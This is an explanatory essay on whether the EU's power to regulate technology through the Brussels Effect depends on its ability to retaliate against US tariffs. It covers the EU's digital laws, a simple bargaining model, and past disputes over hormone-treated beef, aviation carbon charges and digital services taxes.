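# Does the EU's Power to Regulate Technology Depend on Its Power to Retaliate Against Tariffs?

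## How does the EU set technology rules beyond its borders?

The European Union (EU) is a political and economic union of 27 countries that share a single market. Any company that sells in that market must follow its rules, wherever it is based, and many companies find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere than to run a separate business for Europe. EU law on privacy, chemicals or mergers can therefore change what people in Brazil or the United States buy and use, even though they did not vote for it. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) named this process after the city where the EU has its main institutions.

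Since 2025 the United States has tied tariffs on European goods to the EU's technology rules. The EU has prepared retaliation but has not used it. It is unclear whether these conditions weaken the EU's regulatory power, meaning its ability to write rules, enforce them, and have companies and governments elsewhere follow them.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, can amend a proposal and must both approve it. This took almost two years for the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020 and Parliament and the Council adopted in September 2022. The Council decides most single-market matters by qualified majority, a weighted vote of governments, so one country cannot block such a law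 alone.

National authorities usually enforce EU law, and the Commission can take a government to court if it fails to apply that law. For the largest technology companies, however, the Commission itself opens the investigation, decides whether the company broke the law and sets the fine, which the company can challenge in the EU's courts. The Commission is the only enforcer of the Digital Markets Act, according to Eunews, a news site on EU affairs. It is also the main regulator of the biggest platforms under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

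The Commission also runs trade policy. EU countries can't set their own tariffs or sign their own trade agreements, so the Commission negotiates for all 27, on instructions from their governments, and prepares countermeasures when another country raises tariffs. Commissioners take major decisions as a group, so those who approve a fine on an American platform are also responsible for the talks on American tariffs, and they know the fine may affect those talks. If the regulator were an independent agency with no responsibility for trade, a foreign government would have less leverage to seek gentler treatment for its companies.

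Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of her argument, explains why the Commission relies so heavily on regulation. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its GDP, and the Commission can do little on foreign and security policy unless member governments agree unanimously. Rules cost it almost nothing, because companies and national authorities bear most of the expense. She writes that "regulatory power is all it has" as a means of influence. This is slightly overstated, since the EU also has its trade policy, but it suggests why losing regulatory power would hurt the EU more than it would hurt a state with an army and a large treasury.

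### Four laws that reach foreign companies

Four EU laws come up repeatedly in the dispute with the United States. All four are regulations, which in the EU apply directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass them.

The oldest of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs how organisations collect, store and use personal data. It binds organisations established in the EU and those outside it that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

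The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses market power by setting conduct rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that run services such as search engines, app stores and messaging. For example, a gatekeeper must let businesses that sell through its platform make contracts with their customers elsewhere, and may not rank its own products above rivals' products. Ordinary competition law still applies, but it mostly works case by case, after the conduct has occurred. According to the European Commission's *About the Digital Markets Act*, fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can as a last resort order it to sell part of its business.

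The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that connect people in the EU with content, goods or other services, wherever the provider is based. Platforms must act on reports of illegal content, let users contest the removal of their posts, and stop using personal data to target advertisements at minors. The DSA does not define what is illegal, as the European Commission has stressed; other EU and national laws do that. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess the risks they pose to society, submit to audits and share data with researchers. They can be fined up to 6% of global turnover, according to the Council of the EU's official overview of the law, *Digital Services Act*.

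*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, counts 28 services in the DSA's top tier after the Commission added those three in August 2026. Of the services on the European Commission's list, 19 belong to American companies or, in Wikipedia's case, an American foundation. Including Booking.com, a Dutch platform with an American parent, would make it 20. Four more come from companies founded in China. The DSA does not distinguish by nationality, but its rules for the largest platforms apply mostly to American ones, and Washington's complaint starts from that fact.

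The AI Act, the newest of the four, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness, will carry strict duties from December 2027, and AI inside products such as lifts and toys will do so from August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and respect EU copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The law presumes such risks in any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, these rules apply to anyone, inside or outside the EU, who puts an AI system or model on the EU market. The Commission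 has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Fines under the Act can reach 7% of global turnover for banned uses and 3% for most other breaches, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*.

The maximum fine under both the DMA and the DSA rises with a company's worldwide turnover, including its turnover in the United States. For a company with €200 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €20 billion for a first infringement of the DMA and €12 billion under the DSA. The Commission has discretion to set lower fines.

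### How a European rule becomes a worldwide one

The Brussels Effect is an explanation of why a company may change what it does for people in Chicago or São Paulo even though none of these laws orders it to.

Suppose the EU bans an ingredient that an American manufacturer uses in its face cream. If the manufacturer sells a lot of face cream in Europe, it changes the recipe rather than leave the market. Keeping the old recipe for Americans would require a second production line and separate stocks and labels, and some jars might end up in the wrong country. If this costs more than the ingredient saves, the company sells the European recipe worldwide. Bradford calls it the de facto effect when companies apply EU rules in other countries even though no law there requires it.

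The manufacturer is now at a disadvantage at home because it bears the cost of the European recipe, while a smaller American rival that doesn't export can keep using the cheap ingredient. This gives the manufacturer a reason to lobby its own government for a similar ban, which would remove the rival's advantage at no extra cost to the manufacturer. The rival benefits from the manufacturer's higher costs and will fight a ban that would raise its own. If the manufacturer wins, its government writes EU-style rules into its own law, which is known as the de jure effect.

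Lobbying by exporters is only one route to such laws. Governments also copy EU rules because they like them or lack the staff to draft their own, and countries that want to join the EU have to adopt them. Bradford excludes these routes from her theory, which is about markets, but the resulting statutes look much the same. She also regards the de jure step as optional. Companies often keep following the EU's rule even though no other country has changed its law.

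In Bradford's account, companies would mostly prefer a laxer rule but comply because the alternative is worse, so she places the Brussels Effect somewhere between cooperation and coercion. Critics call it regulatory imperialism. Bradford replies that the EU was mainly trying to build its own single market and that its influence abroad was a by-product, though she grants that the motives are mixed. European companies that have already paid to meet a strict rule want foreign competitors to pay too, and the EU openly cited the competitiveness of its own airlines as a reason for including foreign carriers in its emissions trading scheme. Americans who object to the EU's digital laws often argue similarly that rules written for everyone in fact serve to handicap foreign firms.

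### Five conditions, and one that is missing

Many countries have strict laws that nobody abroad follows. Bradford argues that a rule spreads through markets only when five conditions are all met.

The regulator needs a large market. Its influence over a company depends on how much the company sells there compared with what it could sell elsewhere, so the EU's influence varies by industry. EU rules on recycling old cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted. In 2014 Bradford described the EU as the world's largest economy, with 500 million consumers. Since then, the US economy has moved well ahead and the United Kingdom has left the EU, which now has around 450 million consumers according to *Brussels power, not Brussels overreach*, a commentary from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. The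 EU market is still a lot for the big platforms to give up. Google's search engine has about 364 million monthly users there, and ChatGPT has about 159 million.

The regulator also needs the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. Bradford thought in 2014 that few jurisdictions apart from the EU and the United States had this regulatory capacity.

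To set rules beyond its borders, a regulator must also prefer strict ones. A company that faces a strict rule in one place and a lax one in another can satisfy both by meeting the strict one, so the strictest regulator's rule spreads. Until the 1980s, the strictest regulator was often the United States, at least in consumer and environmental protection. The EU took over as it tightened its standards and American regulators did not follow.

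The rule must apply to something that cannot move away, which economists call an inelastic target. Consumers are the standard example. A bank can avoid a tax on transactions by moving its trading to another financial centre, but consumers in Lyon won't move to escape regulation, so a company that wants to sell to them must follow the rules there.

Finally, the product or practice must be hard to split by market, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. The reasons can be economic, as with the face cream, or legal or technical. Mergers are the clearest legal case, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which ended the deal everywhere, although both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared it.

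REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, meets all five conditions. Chemical companies needed their European customers, the EU had the institutions to police some 30,000 substances, its standard was stricter than the American one, and the customers would not move elsewhere. Separate production for each market would have cost too much. Although the American chemicals industry and the US government had tried hard to stop the law, Dow Chemical announced that everything it made would comply with REACH wherever it was sold, and Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated all their products.

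DVDs do not meet the last condition. Film distributors gave discs a different code for each region, which let them vary release dates, prices and censored scenes by region at very little cost. A European rule on the content of DVDs would have changed only the discs sold in Europe. Labour law does not meet the condition either, since an American company can give its staff in Germany the holidays that German law requires and give its staff in Texas fewer.

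Digital services could be divisible or non-divisible. Bradford counted Google's handling of personal data as non-divisible because the company had trouble isolating its European data from the rest. She also warned that technology might remove such difficulties, and that strict rules gave companies a reason to look for ways to remove them. A platform that can detect its users' locations can in principle offer Europeans a different version. How often companies now do so differs from law to law.

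The ability to retaliate against another government is not among the five conditions. The closest condition is regulatory capacity, which includes the power to punish companies but not a state that puts a tariff on European cars. Bradford considered that a foreign government might threaten sanctions to make the EU change a rule. She thought this was a weak check because a trade war is expensive for the country that starts it and such sanctions would often break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. She expected the main limits on EU power to come from divisions inside the EU. The Elcano Royal Institute's commentary, written after tariff threats had become routine, argues that the old logic "has weakened in a harsher geopolitical climate", though it still regards the Brussels Effect as powerful.

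Bradford separates conditions a regulator mostly has to take as given, such as the size of its market and the divisibility of products, from those it chooses, such as how strict its rules are and how much it invests in enforcing them. Her distinction suggests that a tariff threat could do damage through the second group, because it can change what the Commission and the national governments are willing to do, even though it does not move consumers out of Europe or make a data centre easier to split.

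### Tariffs, goods and services

A tariff is a tax on imported goods that the importer pays to its own government when the goods cross the border. An American company that buys a $10,000 German machine under a 15% tariff pays $1,500 in tax. It may absorb that, charge its customers more, press the German manufacturer for a lower price or find a supplier elsewhere. The last two responses are why a tariff threatens the exporting country.

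The United States has a goods deficit with the EU because it buys more physical products from the EU than it sells there. It also has a services surplus because it sells the EU more services, such as software, cloud computing, advertising and finance, than it buys. Each figure is the difference between sales and purchases, not a debt or a loss.

The EU sells more goods to the United States than it buys, so the United States has more imports to tax in a straight exchange of tariffs. The EU's leverage lies more in services. Customs officers can collect tariffs on cars and wine, but online advertising and cloud computing don't pass through customs, so the EU would need other measures, such as limits on market access. Its digital rules apply to these same services, which lets American officials present them as an attack on the part of the trade in which their country does best.

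### Four outcomes to examine

If the EU's power to regulate depends on its power to retaliate, the effects should show up in what the EU and others do, though not necessarily everywhere at once. The EU could keep every law but quietly stop imposing fines, or it could go on fining companies that have stopped applying its rules outside the EU. Four outcomes therefore need separate tests.

1. The laws the EU writes. Dropped, delayed or softened technology laws would count in favour of the claim, provided that American pressure was the cause. That is hard to establish, because many European companies and governments want lighter rules for reasons of their own.
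2. How the EU enforces them. The evidence here is in the investigations the Commission opens, how long they take, how large the fines are, and whether cases against American companies slow down when trade talks reach a delicate point.
3. What companies do worldwide, which is the de facto effect. A company that complies in Europe and withdraws the same protections elsewhere has left the EU's authority at home intact and ended its influence abroad. It may have done so because splitting the product became cheap, with no tariff involved.
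4. What other governments adopt, which is the de jure effect. Governments in Asia or Latin America that shelve EU-style bills may be reacting to American threats against themselves, and in that case the EU's ability to retaliate on its own behalf would have made little difference to them.

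## Why might the power to regulate depend on the power to retaliate?

An EU rule's survival depends on two decisions. A company decides whether to obey the rule or leave the European market, and the EU decides whether to keep and enforce it. Explanations based on market access focus on the company's decision, and retaliation plays no part in them. Explanations based on bargaining focus on the EU's decision, because a foreign government can punish the EU for keeping a rule.

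### The company's decision

Suppose an American platform makes €10 billion a year in profit from its European users, and complying with an EU law would cost it €1 billion a year. It complies because leaving would cost ten times as much. Neither an American tariff on German machinery nor a European tariff on American whiskey changes those figures. As long as the Commission enforces the law, the platform has the same reason to comply during a trade war as before it.

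Some kinds of retaliation could even weaken that reason. If the EU answered a tariff on cars by restricting American digital services, the platform would earn less in Europe and have less to lose by leaving.

Bradford's five conditions follow this logic. In *Market Power Europe* (2012), the political scientist Chad Damro also starts from the market but gives politics a larger role. He traces the EU's power to the size of its market, its regulatory institutions and the contest among interest groups over the rules. American companies take part in that contest, and they can ask the US government for help.

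In *Even Giants*, David Bach and Abraham Newman compare international disputes over securities regulation and personal data. They call domestic regulatory capacity the "missing link" between a large market and influence abroad. It is also one of Bradford's conditions. A tariff does not reduce that capacity, but companies have little to fear from a regulator that is reluctant to use it.

The legal scholar Uta Kohl (2026), in *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’*, adds that a platform makes a commercial decision when it adopts a European standard worldwide, and that the market forces behind that decision change and are outside the EU's control. If she is right, a stronger ability to retaliate would do little to preserve the de facto Brussels Effect once platforms could cheaply offer separate versions in different markets.

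### The regulator's decision

Besides complying or leaving, the company can complain to Washington. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay on his book *All Politics Is Global*, Daniel Drezner borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who cannot easily leave their line of business put more effort into politics. Drezner applies it to groups such as farmers, but it fits the platforms too. The harder it is for them to give up European consumers, the more they gain from persuading the US government to fight the rule.

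A government can use issue linkage, which the political scientist Boram Lee defines as combining several issues in one negotiation. By tying digital rules to tariffs, the United States can make threats over trade, where it has more leverage than it does over digital rules alone. The link also gives European carmakers, whose exports could face tariffs, a reason to care about a law on app stores.

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, found this mechanism in American farm talks with Japan and the EU between 1970 and 1999. European and Japanese farmers had long blocked cuts in farm protection. When negotiators tied agriculture to industrial goods, manufacturers who wanted export markets had a reason to press their governments to make concessions on farming, and more liberalisation followed.

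Davis's evidence only partly supports the bargaining account. In those talks, European exporters could gain something they wanted, whereas under a tariff threat they can only avoid new tariffs. She also found that formal institutions made the linkage more credible, and a threat made outside any agreed negotiating framework lacks that support. She inferred linkage from the institutional setting of each negotiation rather than counting explicit offers and threats, so her results are less direct.

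A government may also link issues for domestic reasons. According to Lee, the United States has long done so to widen support at home for trade liberalisation. The same tactic could widen support for tariffs by giving technology companies a stake in them. American officials might then keep repeating the demand even if they did not expect the EU to concede.

Drezner's own theory falls between the two accounts. He argues that when governments with large markets, chiefly the United States and the EU, agree with each other, they write the rules that everyone else follows. Jonathan Bach (2007), reviewing the book, explains that only great powers can muster enough incentives and disincentives to impose their preferences globally. When these powers disagree and changing their rules would be costly at home, Drezner expects a stalemate, with other countries divided between rival standards. The EU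 could then keep its rules at home without winning the dispute, but it would lose some influence elsewhere.

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that economic power can come from authority over central hubs, as well as from market size and dependence on a particular trading partner. Payments, data and some supply chains run through a few of these hubs. A government that controls one can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in America. The threat mattered because so much of the world's finance depends on American institutions. A government facing such a threat can't judge its exposure from its exports alone.

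### An illustrative model

The bargaining account is easier to examine with numbers. The ones here are invented. Let V be what a rule is worth to the EU, C the damage an American tariff would do, and q the chance that the United States imposes the tariff if the EU keeps the rule. Assume for now that dropping the rule removes the threat. The EU then keeps the rule if

V > qC

Suppose V = 10, C = 25 and q = 0.6. Keeping the rule then has an expected cost of 15, which is more than V, so the EU yields. If a credible threat to retaliate cuts q to 0.3, the expected cost falls to 7.5, which is less than V, and the EU keeps the rule.

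The ability to retaliate matters here only for rules worth between 7.5 and 15. The EU would give up a rule worth 5 and keep one worth 20 whether or not it could retaliate. The bargaining account therefore doesn't imply that every European rule depends on a threat to retaliate.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the EU. Its tariffs would raise prices for European buyers, a cost R of 5. The United States might respond with further measures: a 50% chance of another 20 in damage gives an expected escalation cost E of 10. The EU bears R and E only if the American tariff arrives and it retaliates. Finally, the United States might reduce its military support, at a security cost S of 100. Let s be the chance of that. If retaliation doesn't get the original tariff lifted, the condition becomes

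V > q(C + R + E) + sS

| Case, with V = 10 and C = 25 | Expected cost of keeping the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff threat, no credible retaliation | 0.6 × 25 = 15 | EU yields |
| Credible retaliation, its costs ignored | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 | EU keeps the rule |
| The EU's own cost of retaliating added | 0.3 × (25 + 5) = 9 | EU keeps the rule |
| American escalation added as well | 0.3 × (25 + 5 + 10) = 12 | EU yields |
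| No escalation, but a 5% chance of the security cost | 0.3 × (25 + 5) + 0.05 × 100 = 14 | EU yields |

The security loss differs from the others because European tariffs may not deter it at all. At a 10% chance, the expected security loss already equals the value of the rule, so the EU would yield even if retaliation removed the tariff threat.

A government's threats are less effective if it is known to break its deals, so the assumption that a concession removes the threat favors the United States. Suppose the chance of the tariff were still 30% after the EU dropped the rule. The concession would then cut the risk only from 60% to 30% and save an expected 7.5. That is less than the rule is worth, so the EU would do better to keep the rule even without retaliating.

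### What determines the numbers?

V includes more than the direct benefit of a rule. Giving way to one country may encourage others to make demands. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued in 2025 that the EU would then have to adjust its laws for many countries. *Caught between China and the US* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives another reason for a high V. It argues that regulation is one of the EU's strongest sources of leverage, since whoever sets the standards for a new technology usually goes on to dominate its market. If so, giving up rules to avoid tariffs will leave the EU with less to bargain with later.

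Network usage fees are an example of a low V. European telecoms companies wanted large content providers such as Netflix and Google to pay them according to the traffic they generated. The White House said the EU confirmed in the Turnberry deal that it would not adopt such fees, while the Commission insisted that the DMA and DSA were not open to negotiation. *The Washington Effect*, an essay hostile to EU digital rules, credits the threat of a 30% tariff for the concession on fees, but acknowledges that the proposal already faced strong opposition inside the EU and was unlikely to pass soon. The EU gave up something it hardly wanted, as the model would suggest, but this is little evidence of what it would do with a law it valued.

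For C, *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) gives a rough guide to who would suffer more. It simulates a near-complete break in trade between each pair of 80 economies, with prices fixed and businesses able to replace only part of what they lost. In the simulation, a break between Germany and the United States reduces economic activity by 1.86% in Germany and 0.26% in the United States. A break between Ireland and the United States reduces it by almost 8% in Ireland and 0.24% in the United States.

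These figures overstate the American advantage over the EU because they cover member states individually, while the EU conducts trade policy as a bloc. They also describe a rupture, which would be far worse than a 15% tariff. Still, the difference between Ireland and Germany suggests how hard it may be for European governments to agree on the risks of a trade war.

The trade balance is a poor measure of power. In the simulations, the country with the surplus is the stronger side in only 54% of pairs. The relative size of the two economies explains most of the difference in power, but the goods they trade matter too. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, yet Korea would lose more if trade between them stopped, about 1.2% of its economic activity compared with 0.8% for Australia, because its industries need the fuels and ores it buys. The EU might therefore do more damage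 by withholding a few inputs that American companies can't replace than by taxing a wide range of American goods.

The chance of a tariff, q, can change for reasons unrelated to European retaliation. Friedlander (2026), in *The Limits of Great Power Economic Statecraft*, argues that American leverage fell when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. The remaining legal routes for imposing them take more work. If the EU kept its rules after that ruling, it might have done so because the threat was weaker, regardless of its own ability to retaliate.

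A government can also prepare before anyone threatens it. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models bargaining in which a country sets trade targets in advance so that a rival can't gain from threatening a trade crisis. The defending country in the model also has an advantage that grows with the strength of an informal norm against giving in to coercion. In the simpler terms used here, the targets reduce C and the norm raises V.

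### Would the EU carry out its threat?

Once an American tariff is in place, the EU has to decide whether to carry out its threat to retaliate. With the numbers above, retaliating costs it another 15 in expectation, counting its own losses and American escalation. If the only benefit is the chance of ending a tariff that costs 25, retaliation is worthwhile only when that chance is above 60%. If the US did not escalate, a chance above 20% would be enough.

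Officials in Washington can make the same calculation. If they conclude that the EU fears escalation enough to accept the tariff rather than retaliate, the threat doesn't deter them, and q stays at 0.6.

*Beijing hold'em*, a report on China by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), recommends that the EU "escalate to negotiate", with threats that are capable, clear and credible. The same requirements apply to the United States. The EU needs measures that hurt, and the other side has to know what would trigger them and believe that the EU would follow through. A government can make its threat more believable by approving a list of measures in advance with a fixed starting date, so that backing down requires a further decision. It may also accept a loss in one dispute to be taken seriously in the next, a benefit that the calculation above leaves out.

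A state can retaliate against a stronger one. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulations, a break in trade would reduce economic activity by about 1.4% in China and about 0.6% in the United States. China nevertheless restricted access to its critical minerals as a bargaining tool at the height of its dispute with the United States in 2025, and Washington announced a "framework deal" that June. *The Weaponized World Economy*, an article in Foreign Affairs, presents the deal as the moment when the United States began to experience the kind of pressure it had long applied to others. Friedlander thinks China could use the threat only once, because it prompted buyers to look for other suppliers. Withholding an input may therefore be a strong form of retaliation but hard to repeat.

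### No means, no votes or no will

When the EU does not retaliate, observers often conclude that it can't. That conclusion covers three different situations.

- **The EU lacks the means.** It may have no legal power to act, no agency to carry out the measure, or nothing to withhold that the other side would miss.
- **The EU lacks the votes.** The legal power exists, but too few member governments support using it.
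- **The EU chooses not to.** It has the means and could assemble the votes, but its leaders expect retaliation to cost more than it would achieve.

Farrell and Newman give the example of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks around the world use to arrange transfers. SWIFT is based in Belgium, which should give the EU a powerful chokepoint. However, the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury office that runs American sanctions, and it controlled SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, with American prodding. By contrast, the EU could use its leverage in privacy, where it had well-developed institutions.

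If the EU lacks the legal means to retaliate, a new law can supply them. If it lacks the votes, a more severe threat may unite governments that disagreed about a milder one. Neither helps if leaders are worried about losing American military support, because that risk remains however many legal powers they have.

These situations are hard to tell apart because governments rarely hold a vote they expect to lose, and leaders may blame divided members for a decision they preferred anyway. The EU can also show restraint because deterrence worked, since it never has to retaliate if the United States drops a threat in expectation of retaliation. Evidence that the United States reduced its demands after the EU prepared countermeasures would support that explanation, while a tariff that went ahead without a response would count against it.

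### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different expectations for the four outcomes.

| Outcome | If market access is sufficient | If bargaining power matters |
|---|---|---|
| Laws the EU writes | Changes follow European politics and don't track American demands | The EU drops or softens rules Washington attacks, starting with those it values least |
| Enforcement | American companies face the same pace and similar fines as others in comparable cases | Cases against American companies slow down or end in smaller fines when trade talks are delicate |
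| What companies do worldwide | Companies keep or drop EU rules elsewhere according to the cost of separate versions | Companies also drop them when EU enforcement weakens or Washington objects |
| What other governments adopt | Adoption follows exporters' lobbying and each country's own preferences | Governments most exposed to American pressure delay or abandon EU-style bills |

The effect of American pressure is easiest to detect in enforcement, because the Commission can delay a decision within days and researchers can compare how it treats American and other companies. Legislation changes more slowly, and according to Friedlander, the Commission and national governments already want lighter rules to improve competitiveness. A change that addresses a specific American demand shortly after a threat is therefore better evidence of pressure than a general cut in paperwork.

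For the de facto effect, timing may help to separate the two explanations. If a company stopped applying EU rules abroad just as separate versions became cheap, but still complied fully in Europe, the market explanation is sufficient.

The EU's retaliation on behalf of its own exporters doesn't change other governments' V, C or q. Those governments might keep adopting EU-style rules even under American pressure because, as Kohl suggests, many countries' policies are closer to European regulation than to the American preference for light rules.

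Even strong evidence that the EU gave way under a tariff threat would show only that threats can work. Showing that its power to regulate depends on its power to retaliate would also take evidence that credible retaliation would have changed the result. Finding that evidence requires comparing disputes in which the EU's ability or willingness to retaliate differed, and comparing rules it valued highly with rules it could easily give up.

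## What happened when earlier EU rules met trade retaliation?

Before 2025, foreign governments had punished or threatened the EU over its ban on hormone-treated beef, its carbon charge on airlines and European taxes on digital companies. The EU retaliated only in a fourth dispute, over steel and aluminium, which involved no EU rule.

### Hormone-treated beef

Most cattle on American feedlots receive growth hormones, which make them gain weight faster on less feed. The EU banned these hormones in its own farming during the 1980s and extended the ban to imported meat in January 1989, cutting off about $100 million a year in American sales. A tariff threat in 1987 and a complaint under the trade rules of the time had delayed the import ban but not prevented it, according to *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Johnson, 2014), a report for the US Congress.

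The United States responded with 100% tariffs on $93 million of European food a year. It acted without an international ruling, and the WTO did not yet exist. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that European ministers had tentatively agreed to answer with 100% duties on $140.5 million of American honey, nuts, dried fruit and canned corn. A month later, the newspaper's *EEC Likely to Delay Tough Duties* reported that officials expected the ministers to postpone those duties to calm the dispute. The American tariffs lasted until 1996.

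The United States then won a WTO case because the EU had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. When the EU missed the 1999 deadline to comply, Washington could legally retaliate, but only up to the value of the trade it had lost. The Clinton administration had threatened tariffs on $900 million of goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Impose $116.8 Million in Tariffs on European Imports*. It asked the WTO to approve $202 million, and the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million, less than 0.1% of what the EU sold to the United States that year.

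The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, put 100% duties on products such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard. It mainly targeted France, Germany, Italy and Denmark, and spared the United Kingdom, whose government wanted to lift the ban. The USTR was trying to divide the member states, but no majority formed for changing the rule.

The EU commissioned new studies and reissued the ban in 2003. Five years later, the WTO's appeal judges could not determine whether the new version complied, so they left the earlier rulings in force, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a legal database. This allowed the United States to keep its tariffs and the EU to keep its ban.

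In January 2009, USTR announced a tougher list of tariffs, including one of 300% on Roquefort. Under a deal reached that May, the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef raised without hormones, at first 20,000 tonnes a year and later 45,000. The United States dropped the new list and, in 2011, ended the remaining tariffs. The two rounds of tariffs on European food had lasted about 19 years in total.

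Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled much of the quota, according to the 2017 update of the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, and USTR took steps to bring the tariffs back. The EU then reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for American farmers, phased in over seven years. In return, the United States promised not to reinstate the tariffs, under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Union* (2019). The total quota did not grow, so the EU made the concession largely by leaving less of it for other exporters. The hormone ban still stands. In 2025, American farmers sent 11,340 tonnes of beef to the EU, about a third of their share, according to the Irish Farmers Journal.

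### Carbon charges on flights

Under the EU's emissions trading system, companies must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A law adopted in 2008 extended this to all flights into and out of the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. From 2012, an airline flying from Chicago to Frankfurt would need allowances for the whole journey. The EU's highest court upheld the law in December 2011.

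China, India and Brazil loudly criticised the scheme, according to the environmental group Transport & Environment (2012). China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary do the same to American carriers. Aviation groups later said, in an open letter published by Avionews, that the dispute had put billions of euros of European aircraft sales at risk. They were then lobbying against a new extension, so they had reason to stress the danger.

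The market account assumes that companies decide for themselves whether to comply, and these bans interfered with that decision. An airline might have preferred to pay for allowances rather than give up its European routes, but its own government could forbid it to pay. The EU could fine airlines that did not comply and ultimately ban them from operating in Europe. Using that power against airlines from several large countries would have risked those countries grounding European airlines in return.

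In November 2012, the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" for a year on the charge for flights to and from other continents, while keeping it for flights within Europe. Business Travel News reported that the Commission called this "a gesture of good faith" towards talks at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Transport & Environment blamed international pressure, particularly from the United States. The two explanations are compatible, since the talks gave the EU a way to retreat without abandoning its climate policy. The American law cannot have been decisive on its own, because President Obama signed it about two weeks after the Commission's announcement.

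The EU's later decisions are better evidence that foreign pressure mattered. In a later options paper, the European Commission calculated that a full exemption for intercontinental flights would leave only 26% of the emissions covered, which it called environmentally unviable in the long term. Other options would have covered up to 62%, but the Commission expected them to provoke the same foreign objections. As a compromise, it proposed charging for the part of each flight inside European airspace. Parliament and the member governments rejected even that in 2014 and have renewed the exemption ever since, so the one-year pause has lasted 14 years.

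ICAO eventually agreed on a worldwide scheme, CORSIA, under which airlines buy carbon offsets for emissions above 85% of their 2019 level. In July 2026 the Commission concluded that CORSIA was still too weak and proposed a wider European charge from 2029. It would apply only to departures for airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, a law firm's summary. The charge would cover flights to Turkey and the United Arab Emirates but not to the United States, China, India or Brazil. The Commission says it set the limit to stay close to CORSIA, but the limit also leaves out the main objectors of 2012. The proposal still needs approval from Parliament and the member governments, and ICAO (2026) has objected to it.

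### Digital taxes

A digital services tax (DST) applies to the revenue a company earns in a country rather than its profit, because large platforms can often book their profits elsewhere. In 2018 the Commission proposed an EU-wide DST of 3%. EU tax laws need every member government's agreement, and Ireland, Sweden and Denmark were among those that refused. The plan had failed by March 2019, before the United States opened any tariff case over it.

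France then passed its own 3% tax. In July 2019 USTR began an investigation under Section 301, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unfair. That December USTR concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed duties of up to 100% on French cheese, sparkling wine, handbags and other goods. These goods accounted for $2.4 billion of imports, according to the accounting firm EY (2020). The United States delayed the duties after France agreed to pause collecting the tax during talks at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

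The measure that followed in July 2020 was much smaller, a 25% duty on $1.3 billion of French goods. USTR (2020) set the amount by comparing revenue from the duties with revenue from the tax. It expected France to collect about $450 million from American companies for 2020, while the duties would have raised at most $325 million if imports stayed the same. No WTO arbitrator had approved the amount. USTR suspended the duties for up to 180 days to leave time for negotiation.

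France resumed collecting its digital services tax in late 2020, and the US duties were due to start on 6 January 2021. USTR suspended them again, this time without an end date. It said it did so because it was investigating similar taxes in ten other jurisdictions and wanted a coordinated response (*Suspension of Tariff Action in France Digital Services Tax Investigation*, 2021). French officials had promised a European response if the tariffs went ahead, but the EU did not yet have the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and nothing in USTR's explanation suggests that the warning affected its decision.

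In October 2021, France and four other European countries agreed to withdraw their taxes once an OECD agreement on taxing multinationals took effect, and the United States dropped its tariff threats. That part of the OECD agreement stalled, and France kept collecting its tax.

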